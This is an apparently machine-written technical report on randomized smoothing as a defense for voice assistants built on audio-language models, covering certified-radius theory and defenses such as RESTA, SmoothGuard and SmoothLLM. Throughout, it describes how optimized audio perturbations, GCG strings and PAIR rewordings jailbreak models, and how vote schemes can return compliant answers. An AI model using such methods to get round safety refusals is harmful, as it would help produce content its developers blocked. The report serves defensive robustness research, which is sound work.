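# Randomized smoothing for voice assistants: answering noised copies of a spoken request and voting on refusal

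## Adversarial audio and randomized smoothing for classifiers

Randomized smoothing protects a machine-learning classifier against small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The vote carries a mathematical guarantee that no change below a size the operator can calculate will alter the winning label. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers in 2018 and 2019. Its use for voice assistants is more recent and less settled, mainly because assistants answer in sentences rather than the labels that voting requires.

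The voice assistants in this report run on audio-language models, which are language models that take sound as input directly instead of relying on a written transcript. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. In audio, a jailbreak can be an ordinary spoken question plus a signal so faint that a listener barely notices it.

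### From a waveform to an answer

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each measuring the sound wave at one instant. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the design that most such models share. An encoder turns these numbers into a much shorter sequence of vectors, an adapter reshapes the vectors to fit the input space of a language model, and the language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The older alternative is a cascade, in which a speech recognizer writes a transcript, a text model answers it and a synthesizer reads the answer aloud. Cascades remain a strong baseline, but they discard tone of voice, pass recognition errors to later stages and add delay.

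The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that resamples the recording to 16,000 samples per second and computes the strength of the sound in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Its encoder then compresses the result sixteenfold in time, so that each vector covers about 160 milliseconds. A five-second request starts as 80,000 numbers and reaches the language model as roughly 31 vectors. One component, the Thinker, writes the answer as text, and a second, the Talker, speaks it. The model in *FireRedAudio* (2026) works in much the same way, with 12.5 vectors per second.

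No step along this route reduces the sound to words, which matters for security. *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls the vectors "soft-token embeddings", which occupy the places where the embeddings of written words would go but need not match any word in the vocabulary. Some spoken language models convert speech into discrete units, but according to Arora and colleagues, models that listen to speech and answer in text tend to keep the continuous vectors. A slight change to the samples therefore shifts the vectors slightly, and the language model receives the shifted vectors. In a cascade, the same change would usually be lost in transcription unless it altered a word.

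That gives an attacker many ways to alter a recording. Someone editing text chooses from a finite set of characters or tokens, whereas Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPIRIT* that audio perturbations lie in a continuous space of very high dimension. A simplified calculation suggests why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose that, near a given recording, the model's tendency to comply rises in proportion to a weighted sum of the 80,000 samples. A perturbation that lines up with the weights moves that sum as far as its size allows. A random perturbation of equal size mostly cancels out, and typically moves the sum only 1/√80,000 as far, or about 1/283. Real models are not linear, but the measurements on speech fit this calculation well.

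Those measurements use the signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses in decibels how much stronger the speech is than the added sound. It equals 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their root-mean-square amplitudes. If the speech has an amplitude of 0.1 and the added sound 0.0001, the amplitude ratio is 1,000 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 60 decibels. A higher value means the added sound is quieter relative to the speech, and each additional 20 decibels multiplies the amplitude ratio by ten.

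In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) attacked four speech models they had built at Amazon, using harmful questions that each model had originally handled safely. Perturbations optimized with full access to the model drew harmful and relevant answers 93 to 97 percent of the time, at average signal-to-noise ratios of 62 to 68 decibels. Random noise at a ratio of 30 decibels, more than thirty times larger in amplitude, succeeded in at most 7.3 percent of cases, even though a case counted as a success if any of three tries worked. Djanibekov and colleagues found a sharper contrast on two open models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer) was zero for clean speech and for speech with random noise, but 79 and 92 percent with optimized noise.

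This contrast is the reason to think smoothing might help. If the harmful answer depends on a precisely shaped signal, and random noise alone seldom causes one, then adding fresh noise to the attack may well disrupt that signal, so that the model still refuses. The second condition does not always hold. On SpeechGPT, a public model that Peri and colleagues also tested, random noise alone broke about a fifth of the refusals. Smoothing is exposed to the same failures because it votes on the model's answers to noisy copies.

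Faint added signals are also only one kind of audio jailbreak. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attacks by whether they change the wording, the manner of speaking, the waveform or the model's internal representations. Across ten open models, plainly spoken harmful requests succeeded 7 percent of the time. Wrapping the request in a fictional story raised that to 38 percent, and trying many variations of accent, emotion and similar traits raised it to 46 percent. Their experiments left out optimized waveform perturbations, so these figures cannot be used to rank the kinds of attack. Repeating a request in another accent produces a recording numerically far from the first, so a guarantee about small changes does not cover it.

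### The smoothed classifier and its certificate

The theory is easiest to follow with an ordinary classifier, a function f that takes an input x, here a list of samples, and returns one label from a fixed set. In this setting f is the base model, the unmodified model that does the work. A noised copy is x + ε, where ε is freshly drawn Gaussian noise: every sample receives its own independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often under this noise:

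g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first guarantee for such a construction that worked at the scale of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labeled photographs. Differential privacy is a framework for publishing results computed from a database so that altering one record can change the probabilities of the possible outputs only by a bounded amount. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If noise keeps the output distribution stable in this sense, a label whose average score leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin must stay in the lead after any small change to the pixels. Earlier certified defenses had depended on the internal details of small networks, whereas this one ran the network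 repeatedly, averaged the scores and put confidence bounds around them.

Their bound was valid but loose: the smoothed classifier was always more robust than the bound indicated. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one for Gaussian noise. Take the case of two labels, and let p_A be the probability that f gives the leading label on a noised copy, with p_A above one half. Then g returns the same label for every input x + δ whose perturbation δ has a Euclidean length below

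R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the samples. What this length means for sound is not obvious and needs separate treatment. R is the certified radius, and the certificate is the guarantee that the winning label cannot change within it. The radius is 1.28σ when p_A = 0.9 and 2.33σ when p_A = 0.99, and it shrinks to zero as p_A falls toward one half. With more than two labels, the formula becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the runner-up's probability.

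A vote can resist an attack that the base model does not because the attacker can only shift the distribution of noised copies. The copies form a cloud of points centered on the recording. Adding δ to the recording moves the whole cloud by δ, but the attacker cannot control where individual copies land within it. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so f mostly receives copies it was about as likely to receive before the attack. For a shift of one tenth of σ, the probability of any event, including f returning a given label, changes by at most four percentage points. A single point at which f behaves terribly carries no weight in the vote, even if the attacker knows of it.

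The proof makes this exact by looking for the worst possible base model. Among all functions that give the leading label with probability p_A around x, which one gives it least often around x + δ? The answer comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics on the best way to tell two distributions apart. The worst function splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and puts all its votes for the leading label on the side that the cloud is moving away from. Even then the label keeps a probability of

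Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. Starting from p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5σ can push the probability down to 0.78 at worst, and one of length σ to 0.61. At 1.28σ it reaches one half, which is where the certificate ends. The number of samples in the recording does not appear in the formula, since only the noise along the direction of δ makes any difference.

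Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the vote probabilities alone, because any perturbation beyond it would flip the majority vote of some base model with the same probabilities. A particular classifier can be more robust than this worst case. They constructed a smoothed classifier whose label never changes, although the theorem certifies only an arbitrarily small radius for it. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a perturbation outside the certified radius changes the label, and such a perturbation may well fail as an attack.

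The certificate also does not guarantee that the label is correct. If f usually gives the wrong label on noisy inputs, the theorem certifies that wrong label. A useful smoothed classifier therefore needs a base model that is accurate on noisy inputs, which is why Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noised images. On ImageNet, their best result at a radius of 0.5 was a correct and certified label for 49 percent of test images, while the same smoothed classifier was correct on 67 percent without the certification requirement. At a radius of 3.0, the certified share dropped to 12 percent. The noise level σ controls this tradeoff, because a larger σ increases every radius but also obscures more of the information the classifier uses.

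### Counting votes and computing a radius

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the operator has to estimate it by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues first runs the base model on a small batch of noised copies, 100 in their experiments, to guess which label is most common. It then runs the model on a new, much larger batch of n copies and counts the votes for that label.

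The raw share of votes may overestimate p_A by chance, so the procedure instead uses a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, a standard confidence bound for a proportion. If k of the n votes went to the label, the bound is the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability exactly α, an error rate that the operator picks in advance. Any smaller p would make k or more votes even less likely. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns the label and the radius σ Φ⁻¹(bound). As Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, this radius calculation assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival label, which is why the two-label formula suffices in practice.

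The separate first batch avoids the bias that comes from choosing the winner and bounding its share on the same votes, which favors a label that did well by chance. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact version that uses one batch for both steps. With only two labels the harm is small, since the chance of a false certificate can at most double.

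What does the best possible outcome look like? Suppose all n votes agree. The probability of n agreeing votes is pⁿ, and setting pⁿ = α gives a lower bound of

p = α^(1/n).

If all n = 1,000 copies get the same label and α = 0.001, the lower confidence bound on that label's probability is 0.001 to the power 1/1,000, or about 0.9931. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, so the certified radius is at most about 2.46σ, even for a base model that would give every possible sound the same label. If 10 of the 1,000 copies get a different label, the bound falls to about 0.976 and the radius to about 1.98σ.

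Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) reached this ceiling in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, where they smoothed classifiers for spoken keywords and environmental sounds with 10,000 copies per clip and the same α. The median radius was 3.20σ, exactly the value for 10,000 unanimous votes, at all four noise levels on both collections. The median therefore reflects the number of copies sampled and shows little about how robust the classifier is beyond that radius. More copies raise the ceiling only slowly, and a radius of 4σ requires about 100,000 according to Cohen and colleagues.

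The error rate α is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise leads the procedure to return a radius that is too large, not the share of attacks that succeed. If the radius is not too large, the certificate covers every perturbation inside it, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

An operator who wants only the winning label, without a radius, needs far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues give a second procedure that compares the top two vote counts and abstains when the lead could be due to chance. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 copies of each and on 1 percent with 10,000. They point out that an attacker who cannot flip the vote may still be able to push it close to a tie, making the procedure abstain repeatedly. With an assistant, this would let the attacker deny service but not extract a harmful answer.

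### What the proof relies on

The proof requires the same noise distribution, with the same σ, for the clean and attacked recordings, because it compares two distributions that differ only in their centers. If a system chose σ based on the incoming recording, the attacker's change could alter the noise level as well as the center, and the formula would no longer follow. The noise must also be drawn independently for each copy, because the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes independent votes.

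The other requirement is a finite set of labels, fixed in advance, and a rule that assigns each output of the base model to exactly one label so that the votes can be counted.

The proof does not require the base model to be continuous or smooth, and the operator does not need access to its weights or knowledge of its architecture. The proof therefore applies even to a model available only through a paid interface, provided that the operator can submit noised copies and read the results. Most other certified defenses, by contrast, analyze a network layer by layer and have not scaled to large models.

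The base model may also behave randomly. Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same recording can produce a refusal on one run and a different response on the next. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers this case because it holds for "any deterministic or random function". In the proof, the probability of a verdict at each point replaces the fixed verdict, and the inequalities require only that this probability lie between zero and one. Each run then needs fresh sampling randomness as well as fresh noise, and p_A becomes the probability of the label over both.

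An audio-language model thus meets every condition except the one on labels. Its output is text of open length, and the simplest extension of the method would treat every distinct text as its own class. Seferis and colleagues, who worked on models that take images, call smoothing "essentially useless" in that case, because the number of classes equals the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum answer length. Qwen3.5-Omni has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, which allows some 10¹⁰⁸ different answers of only twenty tokens. Two refusals that differ by a comma would count as votes for different classes. If an assistant refused all 1,000 noised copies of a request, each time in slightly different words, every wording would get a single vote, and the lower bound on its probability would be about one in a million. The procedure would therefore abstain instead of returning a refusal.

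## Combining many different texts: votes on words, tokens and clusters

Two noised copies of a request seldom produce identical answers, even when the base model usually chooses the same next word for both. If the next words matched 90 percent of the time, independently at each position, the copies would produce the same 50-word answer with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) proves that if more than half of the models in a majority vote give the same verdict throughout a neighborhood of the input, the majority verdict cannot change there. The result holds rigorously where outputs are "discrete and unambiguously comparable", which free-form answers are not.

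Researchers have tried to get around this by voting on pieces of text small enough to recur, such as words or tokens, or by grouping similar answers and choosing the largest group. The oldest of these attempts comes from speech recognition, where the output is also text but every copy should produce the same sentence.

### Voting on words in speech recognition

Olivier and Raj (2021) smoothed a speech recognizer in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. They measured accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.02, the transcript of a single noised copy had a word error rate of 63 percent. This noise is loud enough that speech with an amplitude of 0.1 has a signal-to-noise ratio of only 14 decibels. One hundred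 noised copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts. Voting on whole sentences produced a word error rate of 69 percent, worse than using a single copy.

An error rate of 63 percent leaves about 37 words in 100 correct. If errors were independent, a noised copy of a ten-word sentence would be transcribed without error about once in 21,000 tries, so a batch of 100 copies would almost never contain the right transcript. At any single position, however, the right word might appear in 37 copies while the errors scatter over dozens of different words. A vote at that position can then recover the word even though most copies get it wrong.

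To hold such a vote, the system has to work out which words occupy the same position in transcripts of different lengths. Olivier and Raj used ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction), which Fiscus (1997) introduced at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates* to combine the outputs of different recognizers. ROVER matches up the transcripts' words so that the total penalty for mismatches and gaps is as small as possible. It adds one transcript at a time, merging them into a single network, a row of slots that each hold the competing words for one position. It then picks a word from each slot by voting, and can leave a slot empty if most transcripts have no word there.

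Suppose three copies give "turn the lights on", "turn a light on" and "burn the light on". In the first slot, "turn" gets two votes and "burn" gets one. In the second, "the" gets two and "a" gets one. In the third, "light" gets two and "lights" gets one, and in the last, "on" gets all three. ROVER returns "turn the light on", which none of the copies produced. This helps with transcription, because the other copies outvote one copy's errors. It can be a serious drawback when combining answers to a question, since words from different answers may not make sense together.

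With 16 noised copies, ROVER lowered the word error rate from 63 to 50 percent. Training the recognizer on noisy speech helped far more, lowering the rate to 16 percent without a vote and 12 percent with ROVER. The vote removed a quarter of the errors that remained after training, but it could not make up for a base model that performs badly on noisy speech. An operator who smooths an audio-language model without retraining it should expect the same limitation.

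Olivier and Raj also tested the defense against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense. They point out that such attacks can partly break simpler defenses for speech recognition. The attacker could still succeed against the smoothed versions, but only with a perturbation that a listener would find hard to miss. Without smoothing, a successful perturbation had a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels, which means its amplitude was about 4 percent of that of the speech. With the smoothed versions, the ratio was 14 or 8 decibels, which corresponds to 20 or 40 percent.

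The vote did not contribute to that improvement. When Olivier and Raj compared versions with and without ROVER, adding the vote left the required signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. The protection came from the noise and from training the recognizer to handle it, while the vote recovered some of the accuracy lost to the noise.

In a later test, Olivier and Raj (2022) applied smoothing to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, which already copes well with random noise. Perturbations at signal-to-noise ratios of 35 to 45 decibels could nevertheless ruin its transcripts or make it produce a sentence of the attacker's choice. Smoothing reduced the word error rate under attack from 90.3 to 35.6 percent, which is still too high for the recognizer to be of much use. It also raised the rate on clean speech from 3.4 to 9.6 percent, so ordinary users would see nearly three times as many errors.

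### A certificate for one copy's transcript

Olivier and Raj's Proposition 1 applies the theorem of Cohen and colleagues to transcripts by reducing each one to a yes-or-no label. Given a reference transcript s and a threshold k, such as a word error rate of 20 percent, a noised copy is labeled "yes" if its transcript is within k of s and "no" otherwise. The two-label formula then gives the certified radius, with p_A as the probability of a "yes". For σ = 0.02 and p_A = 0.95, the radius is about 0.033. A larger k makes "yes" more common and the radius larger, but the guarantee then allows more word errors. At a threshold of 20 percent, a ten-word request may contain two errors, and one of them could add or drop a "not" and reverse the meaning.

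The proposition covers the transcript of one noised copy, not the sentence that ROVER assembles from many, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose an attacked recording of a ten-word sentence yields 100 noised copies. Of their transcripts, 51 each contain one wrong word, with the errors spread evenly over the ten positions, and the other 49 all contain the same sentence chosen by the attacker. Most transcripts are within one word of the truth. But at every position about five of the 51 have an error, so the right word gets at most 46 votes, the attacker's word gets 49, and ROVER would return the attacker's entire sentence.

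This is an extreme case, and Olivier and Raj never computed certificates for real recordings, so there are no measured radii to compare it with. The proposition is still useful for assistants because it shows how to recover the guarantee for open text by replacing the text with a question about it that has a fixed set of answers.

### Voting on each next token

An assistant's answers are harder to combine than transcripts because there is no single correct wording for the copies to converge on. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) keep the copies' answers from diverging. Their defense, RESTA, works on text models and adds noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the user's words inside the model. It adds no noise to the developer's instructions, since the attacker cannot change them.

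RESTA makes ten noised copies of the user's embeddings and generates one answer from all of them together:

1. The model computes the most likely next token for each of the ten copies.
2. The token with the most votes becomes the next token of the answer.
3. RESTA appends that token, without noise, to every copy, and the process repeats.

Every copy has to continue from the same words, so each vote is on a single token. The number of possible outcomes at each step is the size of the vocabulary, which is far smaller than the number of possible answers. The system also settles the answer from left to right, so a voice assistant could start speaking before the whole text was finished. A method that compares complete answers has to wait until all of them are finished.

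Hase and colleagues save computation by smoothing only the beginning of the answer, which they call response prefix smoothing. In their experiments, the copies vote on the first 20 tokens, and the model then finishes the answer from the original, noise-free input. With ten copies, a 150-token answer takes 330 token computations, compared with 1,500 if the copies vote on every token. The method relies on the known tendency of language models to comply after opening with agreement and to explain a refusal after opening with an apology. However, the original input still contains the attack, and the vote can't stop a model that apologizes for the first 20 tokens and then complies.

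The experiments used published sets of jailbreak prompts and two open models. The results for Vicuna-13B, in percent, depend heavily on the kind of attack. GCG prompts contain an optimized string of characters, while PAIR prompts are fluent rewordings written by a second language model. The win rate is the share of ordinary requests for which a judge model preferred the answer over a fixed reference answer.

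| Vicuna-13B | GCG attack success rate | PAIR attack success rate | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94 | 84.1 | 61.5 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.4 | – | 50 | 60.5 |
| RESTA, σ = 0.8 | 9 | – | 57.7 |
| RESTA, σ = 1.0 | 2 | 30.4 | 50.3 |

Noise that nearly eliminated the GCG attacks still let through almost a third of the PAIR attacks, as one would expect if noise breaks exact strings more easily than persuasive arguments. On a third set of prompts, RESTA cut the attack success rate from 96 to 44 percent on Vicuna and from 69 percent to zero on Llama-2. The loss of usefulness was larger on a stricter test, which uses fixed rules to check whether the model followed instructions such as a required word count. Vicuna's score on that test fell from 47 percent to 31.4 percent at σ = 0.8 and to 27.5 percent at σ = 1.0. SmoothLLM, an earlier defense that scrambles characters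 and votes on whether complete answers are jailbreaks, reduced GCG success to 7 percent, but its win rate was only 27.8 percent.

Hase and colleagues separated the effect of the vote from that of the noise by keeping the token vote and replacing the embedding noise with random character changes. GCG attacks then succeeded 44 percent of the time, and the win rate was 47.5 percent, both worse than with RESTA at either noise level. The token vote alone therefore does not explain RESTA's results.

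The experiments used only attack prompts written in advance against undefended models, so they did not test adaptive attacks. They also did not involve sound. The procedure could carry over to an audio-language model, with noise added to either the encoded sound or the waveform, but how well it would work there is an open question.

### Grouping complete answers

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer each copy in full, then compares the answers. It is designed for models that take images or audio along with text. It adds Gaussian noise to the image or audio, leaves the text unchanged, and collects ten answers, nine from noisy copies and one from the original input. The original is included to preserve quality on ordinary requests, but during an attack it carries the attacker's signal at full strength.

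A small language model called RoBERTa then converts each answer into a vector, and answers with similar content should have vectors that are close together. An algorithm called k-means splits the ten vectors into two clusters, looking for the split that minimizes the total squared distance between the vectors and the centers of their clusters. SmoothGuard keeps the larger cluster and returns the answer closest to its center, so unlike ROVER, it always returns an answer that the model wrote. Su and colleagues reason that most copies give stable answers whose vectors are close together, while the answers influenced by the attack are a minority and lie elsewhere.

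They tested it on two models that take images, using harmful requests in seven categories, each paired with one adversarial image that they had trained in advance. They used Llama Guard, a model that checks text for safety violations, to identify harmful answers. The average attack success rate fell from 41.4 to 23.5 percent on LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.5 to 1.8 percent on Qwen2.5-VL. Results varied widely between categories. On LLaVA-1.5, the success rate fell from 51 to 17 percent for fraud requests, but only from 54 to 46 percent for sexual content.

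On a subset of the requests, the attack success rate fell from a baseline of 59 percent to 31 percent at a noise level of σ = 0.1 and about 26 percent at σ = 0.3, with no consistent gain beyond that. These values of σ apply to images and do not correspond to a noise level for sound. Smoothing had little effect on ordinary performance. On a test of false descriptions of images, Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better with smoothing and LLaVA-1.5 did slightly worse.

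Su and colleagues compared ten clustered answers with the undefended model, but not with the answer to a single noisy copy, so it is unclear how much the clustering contributes. In speech recognition, noise and training accounted for most of the improvement and the vote for relatively little, and the same could be true here. The attack was a fixed image that took no account of the defense, so it is also unclear how well the defense would resist an attack designed against it. The method's description covers audio, but every experiment used images, and Su and colleagues leave audio to future work.

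### Six refusals against four matching answers

These methods treat disagreement differently. Suppose ten noised copies of a harmful request lead to ten answers, of which six refuse in varied wording and four comply in nearly the same words. This is plausible under attack, because some attacks, such as GCG, aim for one particular opening that accepts the request. Refusals have no such shared template, though safety training may supply one.

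Voting on whole answers gives no useful result. If all ten texts differ, each gets one vote and none wins. If two of the four compliant answers match exactly and the other texts all differ, the matching pair wins two to one, and the system returns a harmful answer that only two of the ten copies produced.

ROVER does even worse, because it has to align sentences that aren't versions of the same sentence. The compliant answers agree at most positions and collect up to four votes there, while the six refusals split their votes among "sorry", "unfortunately", "cannot" and other words. The output would probably be the compliant answer, perhaps with a few stray words from the refusals.

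With token voting, the result depends on how the refusals begin. Suppose the four compliant copies favor "Sure" as the first token, two refusals favor "I", and the other four each favor something different. "Sure" wins with four votes. RESTA then appends it to all ten copies, so the six that were about to refuse must continue from a word that signals agreement. The reasoning behind response prefix smoothing suggests that several of them may now comply, which would compound the early mistake. If all six refusals had begun with "I", that token would have won six to four, and appending it would have pushed the compliant copies toward refusal. A model that always refuses with the same stock phrase is therefore safer under token voting than one that words each refusal differently.

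SmoothGuard has the best chance of getting the example right, because a good embedding places differently worded refusals close together. If the embedding does this, k-means puts the six refusals in one cluster and the four compliant answers in the other, and the system returns a refusal. But the embedding also reflects topic, length and style, so k-means may split the answers by one of these instead. In a simplified example, the embeddings lie on a line. The four compliant answers sit at 0, two refusals that discuss the topic at length sit at 3 and 4, and four curt refusals sit at 10, 11, 12 and 13. The split with the smallest total squared distance puts the compliant answers and the two long refusals in one cluster and the curt refusals in the other. The larger cluster has its center at about 1.2, and the nearest answer is one of those at 0. SmoothGuard would therefore return a compliant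 answer although six of the ten answers were refusals.

A second language model could group the answers by meaning more reliably than distances between vectors, but it would add another model that can make mistakes. None of these methods directly counts refusals, a count that would be six to four in this example.

### Which methods keep a certificate

Token voting could in principle have a certificate, though Hase and colleagues do not claim one for RESTA. Given the same preceding tokens, choosing the next token is an ordinary classification problem with the vocabulary as its set of labels, so the theorem gives a radius within which the first token stays the same. Within that radius, the second vote starts from the same text and has a radius of its own, and so on. The complete answer does not change within the smallest of these radii.

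Near-ties between tokens reduce the radius far more than the number of steps does. If the error rate α = 0.001 is divided equally among 20 tokens, and each vote uses 1,000 copies that all agree, the radius falls only from 2.46σ to about 2.33σ. But where the probability of "cannot" is 55 percent and that of "can't" 45 percent, the radius for that token is at most 0.13σ, and it then limits the radius for the entire answer. The choice between the two words makes no difference to the user, but it still counts as a change under the certificate.

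RESTA as tested is far from meeting these conditions. Even if all ten of its copies agree on a token, the lower confidence bound on that token's probability is 0.001^(1/10), or 0.501, which gives a radius of 0.003σ. It also reuses the same ten noise draws at every step, so the copies that choose the opening words also vote on what follows, and the later votes are not a fresh sample. Drawing new noise for each token would solve this, but the model would have to process the whole request again every time. Some of RESTA's best results also used noise that only lengthens or shortens each embedding vector along its own direction. If an attacker turns the vector slightly, its noised copies never coincide with those of the original. The proof requires the two sets of noised copies to overlap, so it does not apply to this noise.

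A certificate can track every token that an attacker might cause, rather than require each token to stay the same. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) does this for models that answer from retrieved documents, a few of which an attacker may have planted. The procedure adds up the next-token probabilities over groups of documents and measures the gap between the top two tokens. If the gap is large, only one next token is possible. If it is medium, two are possible: the top token and the one the model would choose without any documents. If it is small, the attacker might be able to force any token. Starting from an empty answer, the procedure follows every possible branch and produces a set of possible answers.

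*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies votes among models trained on separate parts of a dataset that someone may have tampered with. Its token-level procedure prompts every model again at each token to guarantee that the vote cannot produce a harmful answer. Voting on phrases gave similar guarantees with less computation. Neither certificate carries over directly to noised copies of a recording. A planted document or tampered record affects only some of the voters, and the guarantee depends on how many. An adversarial sound is present in every noised copy, so counting the affected voters would give no protection.

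*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that of averaging numerical predictions that can have several distinct outcomes. If a car may either turn now or wait, averaging the two would describe a movement that no driver intends. The method divides the space of outputs into regions, one for each cluster, smooths within each region, and then picks a region at random in proportion to its share of the copies. In a driving simulator, it led to a risky decision in 2.5 percent of 200 cases, compared with 16.5 percent for a method that averages across outcomes.

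Their guarantee applies the bound of Cohen and colleagues to the probability that a noised copy lands in each region. A first batch of copies determines the regions, and a fresh batch provides the counts. Figueiredo and colleagues note that the proof holds only if the regions stay the same for every input in the neighborhood. The proof gives no certificate for SmoothGuard, which computes its clusters anew from the answers it receives, so an attack can move the boundary between clusters as well as the answers. SmoothGuard also counts the vote of a clean copy, which does not come from the noise distribution that the proof assumes.

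Drawing the boundary from a separate first batch does not fully solve the problem for an assistant, which receives only a recording that may already contain an attack and has no clean version to derive the original regions from. Choosing a cluster at random would also work poorly for refusals. In the example above, even if the clusters perfectly separated the six refusals from the four compliant answers, the assistant would still give the harmful answer 40 percent of the time. Figueiredo and colleagues deliberately keep the smaller clusters because a rare movement by another car can still cause a collision, but an assistant choosing between refusing and complying has good reason to discard them.

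*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) can certify a returned text without clusters or labels, because it works for any kind of output with a suitable measure of distance. It resembles SmoothGuard's choice of the answer nearest the center, but it uses the center of all the outputs together. The smoothed output is the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs under random noise, where a ball is everything within a certain distance of its center. In practice, the procedure returns the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. It guarantees that if the input moves by at most ε₁, the output moves by at most ε₂.

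The proof starts with a ball of radius R around the original output, large enough to contain more than half of the outputs even after the worst perturbation of length ε₁. The smallest ball containing at least half of the attacked input's outputs has a radius of at most R. The two balls must share an output, so their centers are at most 2R apart. Approximating the center with a sampled output raises this limit to 3R. For a perturbation as long as σ, the first ball has to contain at least 84 percent of the outputs for the original input, plus an allowance for sampling error.

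If center smoothing were applied to transcripts, with the number of word changes as the distance, it would give a guarantee for the sentence that the system returns, which Proposition 1 does not. The guarantee could still be weak. If the ball needs a radius R of three word changes, the certificate allows up to nine, which is most of a ten-word request. Counting word changes is also a problem for an assistant's answers, because "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" differ by one word. A small certified change in wording would therefore not rule out a change from refusal to compliance. The certificate would rule that out only if every compliant answer were farther than 3R from the returned refusal.

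Ten copies are too few for this method as well. At Kumar and Goldstein's confidence level, the allowance for sampling error with ten copies is more than 50 percentage points, so the procedure always abstains. Reducing the allowance to five percentage points requires about 1,200 copies.

Clustering does not cause this problem if it is applied to the model's inputs rather than its outputs. *CluCERT* (2025) makes many altered versions of a written input, groups them by meaning and keeps only the largest group. A classifier then labels each remaining version, and the procedure counts the labels. It can derive a certificate from the count because the labels come from a fixed list. Certifying an assistant's answers this way would require a similar list and a rule that classifies each answer independently of the others.

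## Voting on whether to refuse

The shortest useful list has two labels, harmful and harmless. With these, the six differently worded refusals in the earlier example outvote the four compliant answers. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of vote for text models. An audio version needs a different kind of noise, but most of the difficulty in both comes from the rule that labels the answers.

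### SmoothLLM

The procedure has five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a share q of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not.
4. Calculate the share of answers labeled 1. If it is greater than a threshold γ, the vote is 1. Otherwise the vote is 0.
5. Pick at random one of the answers whose label agrees with the vote, and return it.

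Robey and colleagues normally set γ to one half. The share of harmful answers has to be greater than γ to win the vote, so five out of ten is not enough, and with two copies both answers have to be harmful. SmoothLLM returns an answer that agrees with the vote, so if most answers are harmful, it returns a harmful one.

The main results are now history, since they come from 2023 and 2024 and from models that are several generations old. Without a defense, GCG prompts succeeded 98 percent of the time on Vicuna-13B and 51 percent on Llama-2-7B. With random character swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1 percent. Even two copies, with 10 percent of the characters swapped, brought them down to 13.9 and 3.1 percent. On a second, standardized set of prompts, Robey and colleagues used ten copies, changed 5 percent of the characters, and measured these attack success rates in percent:

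| Model | PAIR, no defense | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, no defense | GCG, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82 | 47 | 58 | 1 |
| Llama-2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 12 | 34 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 25 | 1 | 0 |

As with RESTA, the fluent PAIR prompts withstood the defense much better than the optimized strings. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested SmoothLLM and five other defenses on newer open models, using 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources. In one of its case studies, changing characters in the prompt raised the attack success rate.

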